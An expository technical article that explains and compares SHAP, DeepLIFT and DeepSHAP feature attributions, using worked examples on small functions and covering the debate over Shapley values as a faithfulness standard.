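# SHAP and DeepLIFT on simple functions: testing whether feature attributions are faithful to neural networks

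## What SHAP and DeepLIFT compute

SHAP and DeepLIFT explain a single output of a machine-learning model. Both take one example, such as a patient's record or an image, and score every input feature, such as a measurement in the record or a pixel in the image. A positive score means the feature raised the output, and a negative score means it lowered it. A list of these scores is called an attribution. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) introduced DeepLIFT for neural networks and tested it on handwritten digits and DNA sequences. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP for models of any kind and presented DeepLIFT as one approximation to SHAP.

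Neither method scores an output in isolation. Both measure it against a baseline, a comparison input that stands for "nothing in particular": an all-black image, or an average patient. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the example, $b$ for the baseline and $\phi_i$ for the score of feature $i$, with $d$ features in all. The scores then have to account for the whole change in the output:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = f(x) - f(b)$$

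This property is called completeness. Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy, and Shrikumar and colleagues call it summation-to-delta. It constrains only the sum of the scores. If the output rose by 1 and there are two features, the scores (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (40, −39) all satisfy it, so a method needs another rule to choose among them.

Ideally, the scores are faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definition of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, and an explanation can have either property without the other. A heat map that highlights the dog in a photograph labelled "dog" looks right to a person whether the network used the dog or the grass around it. The paper's own example is a judge who reads a prediction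 of reoffending with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

Faithfulness is hard to measure because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, nobody can directly observe a large model's decision process. Researchers instead use proxies, such as deleting the top-scored features and checking how the output changes. These proxies rest on different assumptions, and their results vary across tasks and models. As of November 2026, the thesis still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

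Small functions avoid part of this difficulty. For $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$, anyone can read each input's effect from the formula and compare it with the attribution. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark on this idea and compares its cases to software unit tests, which each check one behaviour. The benchmark has seven generators of tabular data, two of images and one of text. Each tabular dataset comes with a hand-built network, whose designer sets the weights directly so that the function it computes is known.

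Training a network on data generated from a rule is easier than setting its weights by hand, but the trained network may not have learned the rule. If the attribution then disagrees with the rule, the fault could lie with the attribution or the network, and the test cannot separate the two. A hand-built network removes that doubt but is less realistic, a tradeoff Lee and colleagues accept deliberately. Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. A method that fails on a network with two inputs has a fault that complexity cannot explain, but a method that passes may still fail on a network with a million weights.

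### Shapley values and what it means for a feature to be absent

SHAP takes its scores from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. Let $v(S)$ be the profit when exactly the set $S$ turns up. When employee $i$ joins them the profit changes by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. The Shapley value of $i$ is a weighted average of that change over every set $S$ of colleagues who might already be there:

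$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ players and $|S|$ is the number of players in $S$. If the players arrive one at a time in a random order, with all $d!$ orders equally likely, the fraction is the probability that the players who arrive before $i$ are exactly the members of $S$. The members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ different orders, and the players who come after $i$ can arrive in $(d-|S|-1)!$. With three players, $i$ arrives first with probability 1/3, second after a particular player with probability 1/6 (there are two such cases), and last with probability 1/3. In general, each possible number of earlier arrivals has the same total weight, $1/d$.

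A player's Shapley value is the average effect of switching that player on, with equal weight given to every order in which the players can be switched on. The order makes no difference when the payoff is purely additive, but it matters when players interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on which others are already on.

To apply this to a model, we treat the features as players and the model's output as profit. A company can open with half its staff, but a network with ten inputs always needs ten numbers, and it has no input value that means "unknown". We therefore have to define what the model outputs when only the features in $S$ are known. This definition is the value function, and three are in common use. We write $x_S$ for the known features at their actual values and $\bar S$ for the set of unknown features.

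The simplest is to fill the gaps from one fixed baseline:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, b_{\bar S})$$

The result is single-baseline SHAP. It needs no data beyond the baseline itself, and each $v(S)$ takes one run of the model.

Marginal SHAP fills the gaps with values drawn from the data, without regard to the known features, and averages the outputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

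In practice, the draws come from a background set, a sample of perhaps a few hundred rows, and each row serves as a baseline. Because the Shapley formula is linear in $v$, marginal SHAP is the average of the single-baseline scores over the background set.

Conditional SHAP also averages over the data, but draws the unknown features from the examples that agree with the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

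If a patient's weight is known and the body mass index is not, conditional SHAP averages over only the body mass indices that occur with that weight, whereas the marginal version would also pair a heavy patient with a very low index. The two versions give the same result when the features are independent but can differ when they are correlated. Conditional SHAP is also by far the hardest version to compute. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a person 5.879 feet tall. A dataset will contain few other people of exactly that height, perhaps none, so there is almost nothing to average over, and the calculation needs a further model of how the features depend on each other.

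Lundberg and Lee formally define SHAP as the conditional version, but then simplify it to make it computable. Assuming that the features are independent turns it into the marginal version. Assuming that the model is also linear allows each missing feature to be replaced by its average, which amounts to using a single baseline at the mean of the data. This has led to much confusion, because people use the name "SHAP" for different quantities. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) state the general principle that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices of this kind, and that a study should report them. "Exact SHAP" means computed without approximation for a stated value function, whether or not that function was the right one. The choice of $v$ determines the Shapley values, which are, by a uniqueness theorem, the only additive scores with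 a certain set of desirable properties.

All three versions satisfy a form of completeness in which the scores add up to $f(x) - v(\varnothing)$. Here $v(\varnothing)$ is the output with no features known, which is $f(b)$ for the single-baseline version and the average output over the data for the other two.

Exact computation quickly becomes impractical as the number of features $d$ grows. The formula uses all $2^d$ sets of features, more than a million at $d = 20$, and the marginal version runs the model once per background row for each set. Two estimators avoid this by sampling, and both treat the model as a black box.

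Shapley sampling simulates the random arrivals. It draws a random order, starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one by one, and records how much the output changes at each step. It repeats this for other orders and averages each feature's changes. The average is right in expectation, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders drawn. One variant uses each complete order to estimate all the features, which reuses model runs and guarantees completeness. The version Lundberg and Lee compare against estimates each feature separately.

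KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets to the same numbers through regression. Describe each set of known features by a row $z$ of ones and zeros, and look for the additive formula $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ that best matches the model's value $v(z)$ across all such rows. "Best" means the smallest sum of squared errors, where the row $z$ with $|z|$ ones carries the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

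With four features, the weight is 1/4 for a row with one or three features on, and 1/8 for a row with two. Rows with very few or very many features on get the most weight because they show a feature acting almost alone or missing almost alone. The weight is infinite for the empty row and the full row, so the fit must pass through those two points exactly, which is the completeness property again. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights and all $2^d$ rows, the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP fits a sample of the rows, so its scores are estimates that vary somewhat from run to run.

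### DeepLIFT, from the output back to the inputs

DeepLIFT uses the internal structure of a neural network, so it is not a black-box method. A neural network is a stack of layers made up of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The most common such function is the ReLU, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise.

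Scoring a network's inputs by the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input, takes little compute because a single backward pass yields all the slopes. A popular refinement, gradient times input, multiplies each slope by the input's value. Shrikumar and colleagues motivate DeepLIFT with two tiny networks for which these scores are wrong.

One of them shows saturation. Let

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2), \qquad y = 1 - h$$

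The output $y$ rises with $i_1 + i_2$ until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. At $i_1 = i_2 = 1$, both slopes are zero, so both scores are zero, even though the two inputs together raised the output from 0 to 1. Resetting one input to zero and rerunning the network also gives that input a score of zero, because the other input is enough to keep the output at 1.

The other network, a single ReLU with a bias of −10, shows the threshold problem. It outputs 0 until its input passes 10. At that point the gradient jumps from 0 to 1, so gradient times input jumps from 0 to just over 10, even though the output barely changes.

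Both faults come from using the slope at one point. DeepLIFT uses differences over the whole distance from the baseline instead. The network runs twice, on the baseline and on the example, and every unit $t$ gets a difference $\Delta t = t - t^0$, its value on the example minus its value on the baseline. The method then assigns to each input $x$ of a unit $t$ a contribution $C_{\Delta x \Delta t}$, the share of $\Delta t$ that it puts down to $\Delta x$, under the condition that the shares add up to $\Delta t$. Dividing by the size of the input's own change gives the multiplier:

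$$m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}$$

A multiplier is a slope taken over a finite step, and multipliers combine across layers as slopes do. If inputs $x_i$ feed units $u_k$, which feed an output $z$, the chain rule multiplies the two multipliers along each route and adds up the routes:

$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta z} = \sum_k m_{\Delta u_k \Delta z}\, m_{\Delta x_i \Delta u_k}$$

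This preserves completeness. If we multiply both sides by $\Delta x_i$ and sum over $i$, the contributions to each $u_k$ on the right add up to $\Delta u_k$, which leaves $\sum_k m_{\Delta u_k \Delta z}\Delta u_k = \Delta z$. So if the scores add up correctly at every unit, they add up for the whole network, and one backward pass computes them all. We still need to define the multipliers for each kind of unit.

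For the weighted sum inside a unit, $y = c + \sum_i w_i x_i$, DeepLIFT uses the Linear rule:

$$C_{\Delta x_i \Delta y} = w_i\,\Delta x_i, \qquad m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y} = w_i$$

The bias $c$ is the same in both runs and drops out of the difference, so it never receives any of the score.

For a nonlinear function with a single input, $y = g(x)$, the basic choice is the Rescale rule. Only one input can have caused the change, so it gets all of it:

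$$C_{\Delta x \Delta y} = \Delta y, \qquad m_{\Delta x \Delta y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

When $\Delta x$ is very small the division becomes unstable, and the ordinary slope takes the multiplier's place.

These two rules are enough to fix the attributions for the saturated network. With (0, 0) as the baseline, moving to (1, 1) changes the sum inside the ReLU from 1 to −1 and $h$ from 1 to 0. The Rescale multiplier is the ratio of the change in $h$ to the change in the sum, $(-1)/(-2) = \tfrac12$. The weight from each input into the sum is −1, and so is the weight from $h$ to $y$, so each input's total multiplier is $(-1) \times \tfrac12 \times (-1) = \tfrac12$. Each input changes by 1, so each scores 1/2. The Shapley values for the same baseline are also 1/2 each, because whichever input is switched on first takes the output to 1 and the other then adds nothing.

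Rescale has a weakness of its own, which shows up when positive and negative influences meet inside one unit. The rule looks only at their sum. If +3 and −1 enter a ReLU, the rule registers a change of +2 and no trace of how much cancelled on the way. For this Shrikumar and colleagues added the RevealCancel rule. It splits the change in the ReLU's input into a positive part $\Delta x^+$, the sum of all the positive terms $w_i \Delta x_i$, and a negative part $\Delta x^-$, the sum of all the negative ones. Then it measures the effect of each part twice, once with the other part absent and once with it present, and takes the mean:

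$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\bigl[g(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - g(x^0)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[g(x^0 + \Delta x^+ + \Delta x^-) - g(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\bigr]$$

$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac12\bigl[g(x^0 + \Delta x^-) - g(x^0)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[g(x^0 + \Delta x^+ + \Delta x^-) - g(x^0 + \Delta x^+)\bigr]$$

The two parts get separate multipliers, $\Delta y^+/\Delta x^+$ and $\Delta y^-/\Delta x^-$, and travel back through the network separately. (This calls for a small repair to the Linear rule. A unit's positive and negative parts can cancel to give $\Delta x_i = 0$ while both are large, and in that case half the weight $w_i$ goes to each sign so that the parts are not lost.)

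For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the output is 2. Rescale has a multiplier of 2/2 = 1 and returns (3, −1). RevealCancel gives the positive part $\tfrac12(3 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 0) = 2.5$ and the negative part $\tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 3) = -0.5$, so it returns (2.5, −0.5). Both attributions add up to 2. The RevealCancel values match the Shapley values exactly because the two formulas above are the Shapley formula for a game with two players, the positive part and the negative part, and each part here contains a single input. When several inputs fall into the same part, RevealCancel divides the part's total among them in proportion to $w_i \Delta x_i$, but their Shapley values need not follow that proportion.

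Rescale is sometimes better than RevealCancel. If a ReLU stays inactive because its input is only noise, Rescale passes back zero, while RevealCancel may pass back something because it considers the positive part of the input without the negative. On their simulated DNA task, Shrikumar and colleagues got less noisy scores by using Rescale on the convolutional layers, which scan for short patterns, and RevealCancel on the fully connected layer after them. "The DeepLIFT score" is therefore an incomplete description without the rule, just as "the SHAP score" is incomplete on its own.

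The scores also depend on which output is explained. Classifiers usually end in a sigmoid or softmax, which turns the final sum into a probability. Suppose the sum is $x_1 + x_2$, the output is its sigmoid, and the baseline is (0, 0), where the sigmoid equals 0.5. At (50, 0) the output is practically 1 and the scores are 0.5 and 0. At (100, 100) the output is still practically 1 but the scores are 0.25 each, so the score of $x_1$ has halved although its value has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the sum before the sigmoid or softmax is applied. With a softmax over several classes, they also subtract each input's mean score across the classes from its score for each class, because adding the same amount to every class's sum leaves the probabilities unchanged.

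### Two functions on which the methods must agree

For the linear function $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$, the output is $f(3,1) = 4$ at the example (3, 1) and $f(1,0) = 3$ at the baseline (1, 0), so the scores must add up to the difference, 1.

Single-baseline SHAP averages each feature's contribution over two orders. Switching on $x_1$ first takes the output from 3 to $f(3,0) = 7$, a change of +4, and switching on $x_2$ then takes it from 7 to 4, a change of −3. In the other order, $x_2$ takes the output from 3 to $f(1,1) = 0$, a change of −3, and $x_1$ then takes it from 0 to 4, a change of +4. The averages are (4, −3). KernelSHAP gives the same attributions, because with $\phi_0 = 3$ the coefficients 4 and −3 fit all four values 3, 7, 0 and 4 exactly. For DeepLIFT, the differences from the baseline are 2 and 1 and the Linear rule's multipliers are 2 and −3, so the products are also (4,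 −3).

The agreement holds for every linear function, because a feature's effect is the same whatever order the features are added in. Single-baseline SHAP and DeepLIFT both reduce to $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, and marginal SHAP reduces to $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$. Lundberg and Lee give the marginal formula but mistakenly set $\phi_0$ to the bias, which is 1 in this example. With that constant, $\phi_0$ and the scores add up to $f(x)$ only if the weighted feature means sum to zero, as they do for data centred on zero. In general $\phi_0$ has to be the average output, which is 3 for the single baseline here.

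Gradient times input returns (6, −3) for the same example, because multiplying a slope by the raw input amounts to using a baseline of zero. These scores correctly add up to 3, the change in output from (0, 0), where the output is 1. Even for a linear function, then, the correct scores depend on the baseline. Benchmarks also fix a baseline. The controlled benchmark in *AGOP-IxG* (2026) includes a task with twenty features, of which only five matter. Its ground truth (the scores that a test counts as correct) is the absolute value of each feature's weight times its distance from its mean, rescaled so that the scores add up to 1. With means of (1, 0), this would turn (4, −3) into 4/7 and 3/7. Apart from the absolute values and the rescaling, this is the formula for marginal SHAP.

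The other function is the threshold unit, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$, at $x = 12$ with baseline 0. With one feature, there is only one order in which to add features, so the Shapley value is $f(12) - f(0) = 2 - 0 = 2$. DeepLIFT's Linear rule passes the change of 12 into the ReLU, whose output changes by 2. The Rescale multiplier is therefore 2/12, and the score is $12 \times 2/12 = 2$.

Here the methods had no freedom at all. Completeness says that the scores sum to 2, and a sum with one term leaves nothing to divide. Any complete method gives the same answer, including integrated gradients, which adds up the slopes along a straight line from baseline to input. Gradient times input is not complete, and it shows:

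| Input $x$ | Output | Gradient times input | DeepLIFT and single-baseline SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.01 | 0.01 | 10.01 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

At $x = 12$ it credits the input with 12, although the output is only 2. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the remaining −10 as assigned to the bias. A mismatched baseline does not explain the discrepancy here, since all the methods in the table measure from zero. Lee and colleagues include the same kind of function in their benchmark, with the threshold at 100, to test whether scores stay stable when the input changes very slightly.

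Saturation also affects attributions for one-input functions. Sarpong and Commey use $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, where the output is 0.993 above its value at zero but the slope has dropped to 0.034. Gradient times input gives 0.034, while DeepLIFT with Rescale and single-baseline SHAP both give 0.993, for the same reason as before. A test like this can identify methods that lack completeness but can't distinguish between methods that have it.

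### DeepSHAP and the background set

DeepLIFT as described so far uses one baseline, while marginal SHAP averages over many. DeepSHAP combines the two methods. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 version keeps DeepLIFT's backward pass and uses the mean of the data as its single baseline. It defines each component's multiplier as that component's own SHAP value divided by the input's difference from the baseline. This gives the Linear rule for a weighted sum and the Rescale rule for a function with one input.

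The mean turned out to be the wrong baseline for nonlinear models, because their output at the average input can differ from their average output. The threshold unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ at $x = 12$ is again an example. With a background set of two values, 0 and 11, the mean is 5.5, where the output is 0, so a single baseline at the mean gives a score of 2. The outputs at 0 and 11 are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so marginal SHAP gives $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$.

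*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) corrected this. Its DeepSHAP computes a separate attribution against each member of the background set and averages the results. In the example, the scores are 2 against the baseline 0 and 1 against the baseline 11, and their average is the correct score, 1.5. This works in general because marginal SHAP is a sum over orders of an average over baselines, and swapping the sum and the average gives an average of single-baseline SHAP scores. The same team's *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) repeats the objection to a single average baseline and extends the Rescale rule to chains of models that are not all neural networks.

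The theorem guarantees exact marginal scores only if the single-baseline scores being averaged are exact. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT-style scores, which are exact only in certain cases. Chen, Lundberg and Lee show that they are exact for a fully linear network by multiplying the weights along each path from input to output. DeepSHAP is not exact for every composition of linear and ReLU layers with a single fixed baseline, although Sarpong and Commey state that it is. For the ReLU of $x_1 - x_2$ above, which is such a composition, the Rescale rule returned (3, −1), but the Shapley values are (2.5, −0.5).

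Chen, Covert and colleagues therefore class DeepLIFT as a biased estimator of single-baseline SHAP and DeepSHAP as a biased estimator of marginal SHAP. In 2022, they knew of no method for conditional SHAP specific to deep networks. KernelSHAP's scores vary around the exact values and converge to them as the number of model runs grows. DeepSHAP with a fixed background set instead returns the same scores every time, using roughly one backward pass per baseline, and more computation does not reduce any error in them.

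## The case for Shapley values as the standard DeepLIFT should meet

When Chen and colleagues class DeepLIFT as a biased estimator, they assume it has a true value to estimate, which they take to be the Shapley values. The argument for this standard comes from Lundberg and Lee, who invented SHAP. Their 2016 paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, first connected DeepLIFT to Shapley values and called DeepLIFT's rules for passing credit backwards "intuitive, but arbitrary". Their 2017 paper proposed removing the arbitrariness by listing the properties any good attribution should have and finding which attributions have them all.

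### Three properties and one solution

Lundberg and Lee observe that six existing methods, including DeepLIFT, all explain a prediction as a constant plus one score for each feature that is present. They then require three properties of such explanations. The first, local accuracy, is another name for completeness. The second, missingness, requires that a feature absent from the example score zero. DeepLIFT has both of these properties.

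The third property, consistency, compares two models on the same example. Let $v$ and $v'$ be their value functions. If

$$v'(S \cup \{i\}) - v'(S) \;\ge\; v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

for every set $S$ of other features, then the score of feature $i$ must be at least as high for the model with $v'$ as for the model with $v$. In other words, if a change to the model increases a feature's effect, or leaves it the same, whichever other features are on, the feature's score must not fall.

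Decision trees illustrate why this matters. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares two small models of disease risk. Model A gives a risk of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. Model B is the same except that a cough adds 10. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average risk is 20 in A and 25 in B. An older method, named after Saabas, follows a patient down the tree and credits each split with the change in average risk. For a patient with both symptoms, tree A splits on fever first, which raises the average from 20 to 40, and then on cough, which raises it to 80, so cough scores 40. Tree B splits on cough first, which raises the average from 25 to 50, so cough scores only 25 even though it matters more in B. If scores can move in the wrong direction like this, a higher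 score is no evidence that a feature matters more. Shapley values average over both orders, and cough's score rises from 30 in A to 35 in B.

Lundberg and Lee's theorem is that, for a given value function, only Shapley values have all three properties. One of their test functions, the maximum, illustrates the reasoning. Three men take a quiz and together earn \$1 for each question in the best individual score. They get 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so they earn \$5. The man with 0 never changes the maximum, so his Shapley value is 0. If the man with 5 joins before the man with 4, he adds \$5 and the other adds nothing. In the opposite order, the man with 4 adds \$4 and the man with 5 adds \$1. Averaging each man's contributions over the two orders gives Shapley values of (3, 2, 0).

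The properties lead to the same scores without any averaging over orders. Start from a simpler set of payoffs and build up to the maximum:

| | Nobody | Only the man with 5 | Only the man with 4 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Add 5 whenever the man with 5 is in | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Add 4 whenever the man with 4 is in | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

At the start the two men are interchangeable, so each gets half of −4, or −2. In the next row, the man with 4 has the same effect as before (0 alone, −4 after the other), so consistency, applied in both directions, keeps his score at −2. The scores must add up to 1, which leaves 3 for the man with 5. In the last row, the effect of the man with 5 has not changed (5 alone, 1 after the other), so he keeps his 3 and the man with 4 gets the remaining 2.

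The first step used symmetry, a property not on the list, which requires interchangeable features to get equal scores. Lundberg and Lee included it among their axioms in 2016 but dropped it in 2017, arguing that consistency already implies it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) showed that this is false with a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Van Batenburg (2025) gives the general argument in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, using a rule that scores each feature by its effect in a single fixed order. The scores add up, and missing features score zero. Consistency holds too, because each score is one of the effects that consistency compares. Yet if the man with 5 always joins first, this rule returns (5, 0, 0) for the quiz, the attribution that Lundberg and Lee wanted to exclude.

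Van Batenburg also corrects the weights in the printed formula, which in a small example give scores that add up to 1 instead of 2, and proves a repaired theorem that includes symmetry. The repair barely weakens the argument, since hardly anyone would defend unequal scores for interchangeable features. But Lundberg and Lee infer that any method that departs from Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. This does not follow, because such a method could violate symmetry instead. The case against DeepLIFT therefore has to show an actual violation.

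### Where DeepLIFT breaks consistency

A violation takes only two inputs. Compare $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ with $g = 1.05\,x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3)$, both at (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0):

| | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of $x_1$ when switched on first | 3 | 3.15 |
| Effect of $x_1$ when switched on after $x_2$ | 2 | 2.15 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 2.5 | 2.65 |
| DeepLIFT score of $x_1$, Rescale | 3 | 2.4 |
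| DeepLIFT score of $x_1$, RevealCancel | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The effect of $x_1$ is larger in $g$ in both orders, but its DeepLIFT score is lower under either rule. In $g$, the sum inside the ReLU goes from −3 to 1 while the unit's output goes from 0 to 1. Both rules therefore use a multiplier of 1/4 and attribute three quarters of the reduction to $x_1$. The Shapley calculation attributes only half to it, because neither input can push the sum above zero on its own. DeepLIFT's multipliers depend on values inside the network, but consistency requires that scores depend only on the outputs.

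Shrikumar and colleagues write that DeepLIFT "can be thought of as a fast approximation" of Shapley values, if "including" an input means setting it to its actual value instead of its baseline value. They present RevealCancel as an improved approximation and motivate it with the example of the minimum of two inputs, where Rescale gives one input all the credit. Since they offer DeepLIFT as an approximation of Shapley values, it is fair to criticize it for how far its attributions differ from those values.

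Chen and colleagues measured that distance in their 2019 paper on DeepSHAP. They took the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+100)$ with a baseline of zero, drew 100 examples with inputs between −1000 and 1000, and computed the mean absolute error of each rule against exact Shapley values. A modified RevealCancel rule had a much smaller error than Rescale and a somewhat smaller one than the original RevealCancel. The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues describes DASP, a slower method that passes probability distributions through the network, as less biased than DeepLIFT.

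Applied strictly, the standard also counts against DeepSHAP, SHAP's own approximation for neural networks. Sundararajan and Najmi consider $x_1x_2x_3$ with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, where the Shapley values are 1/3 each. DeepSHAP computes Shapley values for each component of the network and combines them, so its scores depend on how the network orders the multiplication. If the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, DeepSHAP returns (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), and if it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Both networks compute the same function, so consistency requires the same scores. The theorem supports exact Shapley values, but that support does not extend to a method just because it uses them as building blocks.

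### Evidence from people and from digits

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit as Shapley values do. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and described two simple models to them as stories. One story was the quiz, and the other was about a sickness score, which is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, whichever symptom is counted first adds 5 and the other then subtracts 3. Averaging over the two orders gives each symptom a Shapley value of $\tfrac12(5-3)=1$.

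Thirty people answered the sickness question and 52 answered the quiz question. Lundberg and Lee took the most common answer to each as the human explanation, and it agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods they tested. For the sickness score, they compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs on altered copies of the example. For the quiz, they also compared it with DeepLIFT, which at the time used the gradient at a maximum. The gradient is 1 for the largest input and 0 for the rest, which gives (5, 0, 0). Shrikumar and colleagues had themselves listed how to treat maximum operations as an open question. Lundberg and Lee proposed using the exact Shapley values of the maximum, which can be computed in about $M^2$ steps instead of $M2^M$ by sorting the $M$ inputs.

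People can disagree a good deal even when one answer is the most common. In their 2018 tree paper, Lundberg and colleagues gave 34 people model A and asked them to divide the rise in risk from 20 to 80 between fever and cough. The largest group chose the equal split, (30, 30), but a smaller group gave more to fever and a few gave more to cough. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) repeated the exercise with 33 people and models for AND, OR, XOR (exactly one of two) and a plain sum, and found that the Shapley-based methods matched the consensus in all twelve cases.

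These studies are weaker evidence about consistency than they might seem. The two symptoms are interchangeable in both the sickness score and model A, so any method that satisfies completeness and symmetry gives (1, 1) and (30, 30), whether or not it is consistent. Of the three stories, only the quiz distinguishes Shapley values from other complete and symmetric methods, and its result comes from 52 people.

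Another objection is that agreement with people is evidence of plausibility, not of faithfulness. Defenders reply that this depends on what the people know. Lundberg and Lee assume that a good explanation should agree with the explanations of humans "who understand that model", and *Explainable AI for Trees* uses simple models for the same reason. A participant who knows the whole rule cannot be misled by a plausible account of how it works, as someone looking at a heat map can. This is a fair reply, but knowing the rule for the quiz does not settle how to divide the \$5, and a story about men sharing money may lead participants to answer according to what seems fair. The studies do support a claim about communication, which is that if people read scores as shares of credit, Shapley values are less likely than (5, 0, 0) to mislead them about a maximum.

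The remaining experiment, which did not depend on human judgment, used a test Shrikumar and colleagues had designed on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. To turn an 8 into a 3, they subtracted each pixel's score for "3" from its score for "8" and erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels, or 20% of the image. They measured how far the network's log-odds moved from 8 towards 3. Over 1,000 images per conversion, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did better than the gradient-based methods, and replacing RevealCancel with Rescale made the results worse.

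Lundberg and Lee reran the 8-to-3 test on 20 random images with the original DeepLIFT, the newer version designed to be closer to Shapley values, LIME, and KernelSHAP with 50,000 samples. They report that methods that estimated Shapley values more accurately were better at changing the digit. Together with the earlier result on Rescale, this suggests that moving towards Shapley values helps on this task. But it is weak support for a general standard, because the sample is small and the methods explained slightly different quantities. DeepLIFT scored the layer before the softmax, while KernelSHAP and LIME scored the network's final output. The test also measures the joint effect of erasing 157 pixels, whereas a Shapley value averages one pixel's effect over sets of every size.

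### Unique only once the value function is fixed

The most serious objection is that the theorem assumes a value function without specifying which one to use. In the sickness score example, the attributions of (1, 1) assume that an unknown symptom is absent. Marginal SHAP instead fills in unknown symptoms from a population, and here we assume all four combinations are equally common in it. The average sickness score is then 3. Knowing about one symptom raises it to 3.5, and learning about the other lowers it to 2, so each symptom's Shapley value is $\tfrac12(0.5-1.5)=-0.5$. Both sets of attributions are exact Shapley values for the same patient and model, but each symptom raises the score in the first and lowers it in the second.

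Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness result "meaningless" because there are so many possible value functions. The axioms constrain $v$, they argue, while users care about $f$, and with some choices of $v$ a feature that the model never uses can receive credit. They prove a different theorem, with axioms stated for the model itself. Many methods satisfy completeness, linearity and symmetry, give unused features zero, and produce scores that don't depend on units of measurement. Only single-baseline SHAP remains if raising a feature must also never lower its score in a function that never decreases with that feature. Replacing that last requirement with proportionality leaves only integrated gradients. Proportionality means that when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, the scores are in proportion to the inputs. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), integrated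 gradients gives (180, 36) and single-baseline SHAP gives (170, 46).

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), from Lundberg and Lee's group, reply to the objection about value functions in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They accept that the theorem does not determine $v$ and argue that the purpose of the explanation should. Marginal SHAP suits an applicant refused a loan who wants to know about the bank's model, while conditional SHAP suits a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response, who cares more about the underlying biology than about one fitted model.

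For the loan case, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and set up to ten of each applicant's top-ranked features to their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when the marginal ranking chose the features. For the gene case, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes measured in leukaemia patients, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. The loan result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is set to its average. The gene result is more informative, because the simulation determined the relevant genes independently of either score.

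For DeepLIFT, defenders of Shapley values have a better answer than an appeal to purpose. DeepLIFT already requires a baseline, and Shrikumar and colleagues' definition of including an input gives the value function of single-baseline SHAP. A user who accepts DeepLIFT's set-up has therefore already chosen a value function, which the theorem leaves open. The remaining dispute is whether to accept consistency and symmetry.

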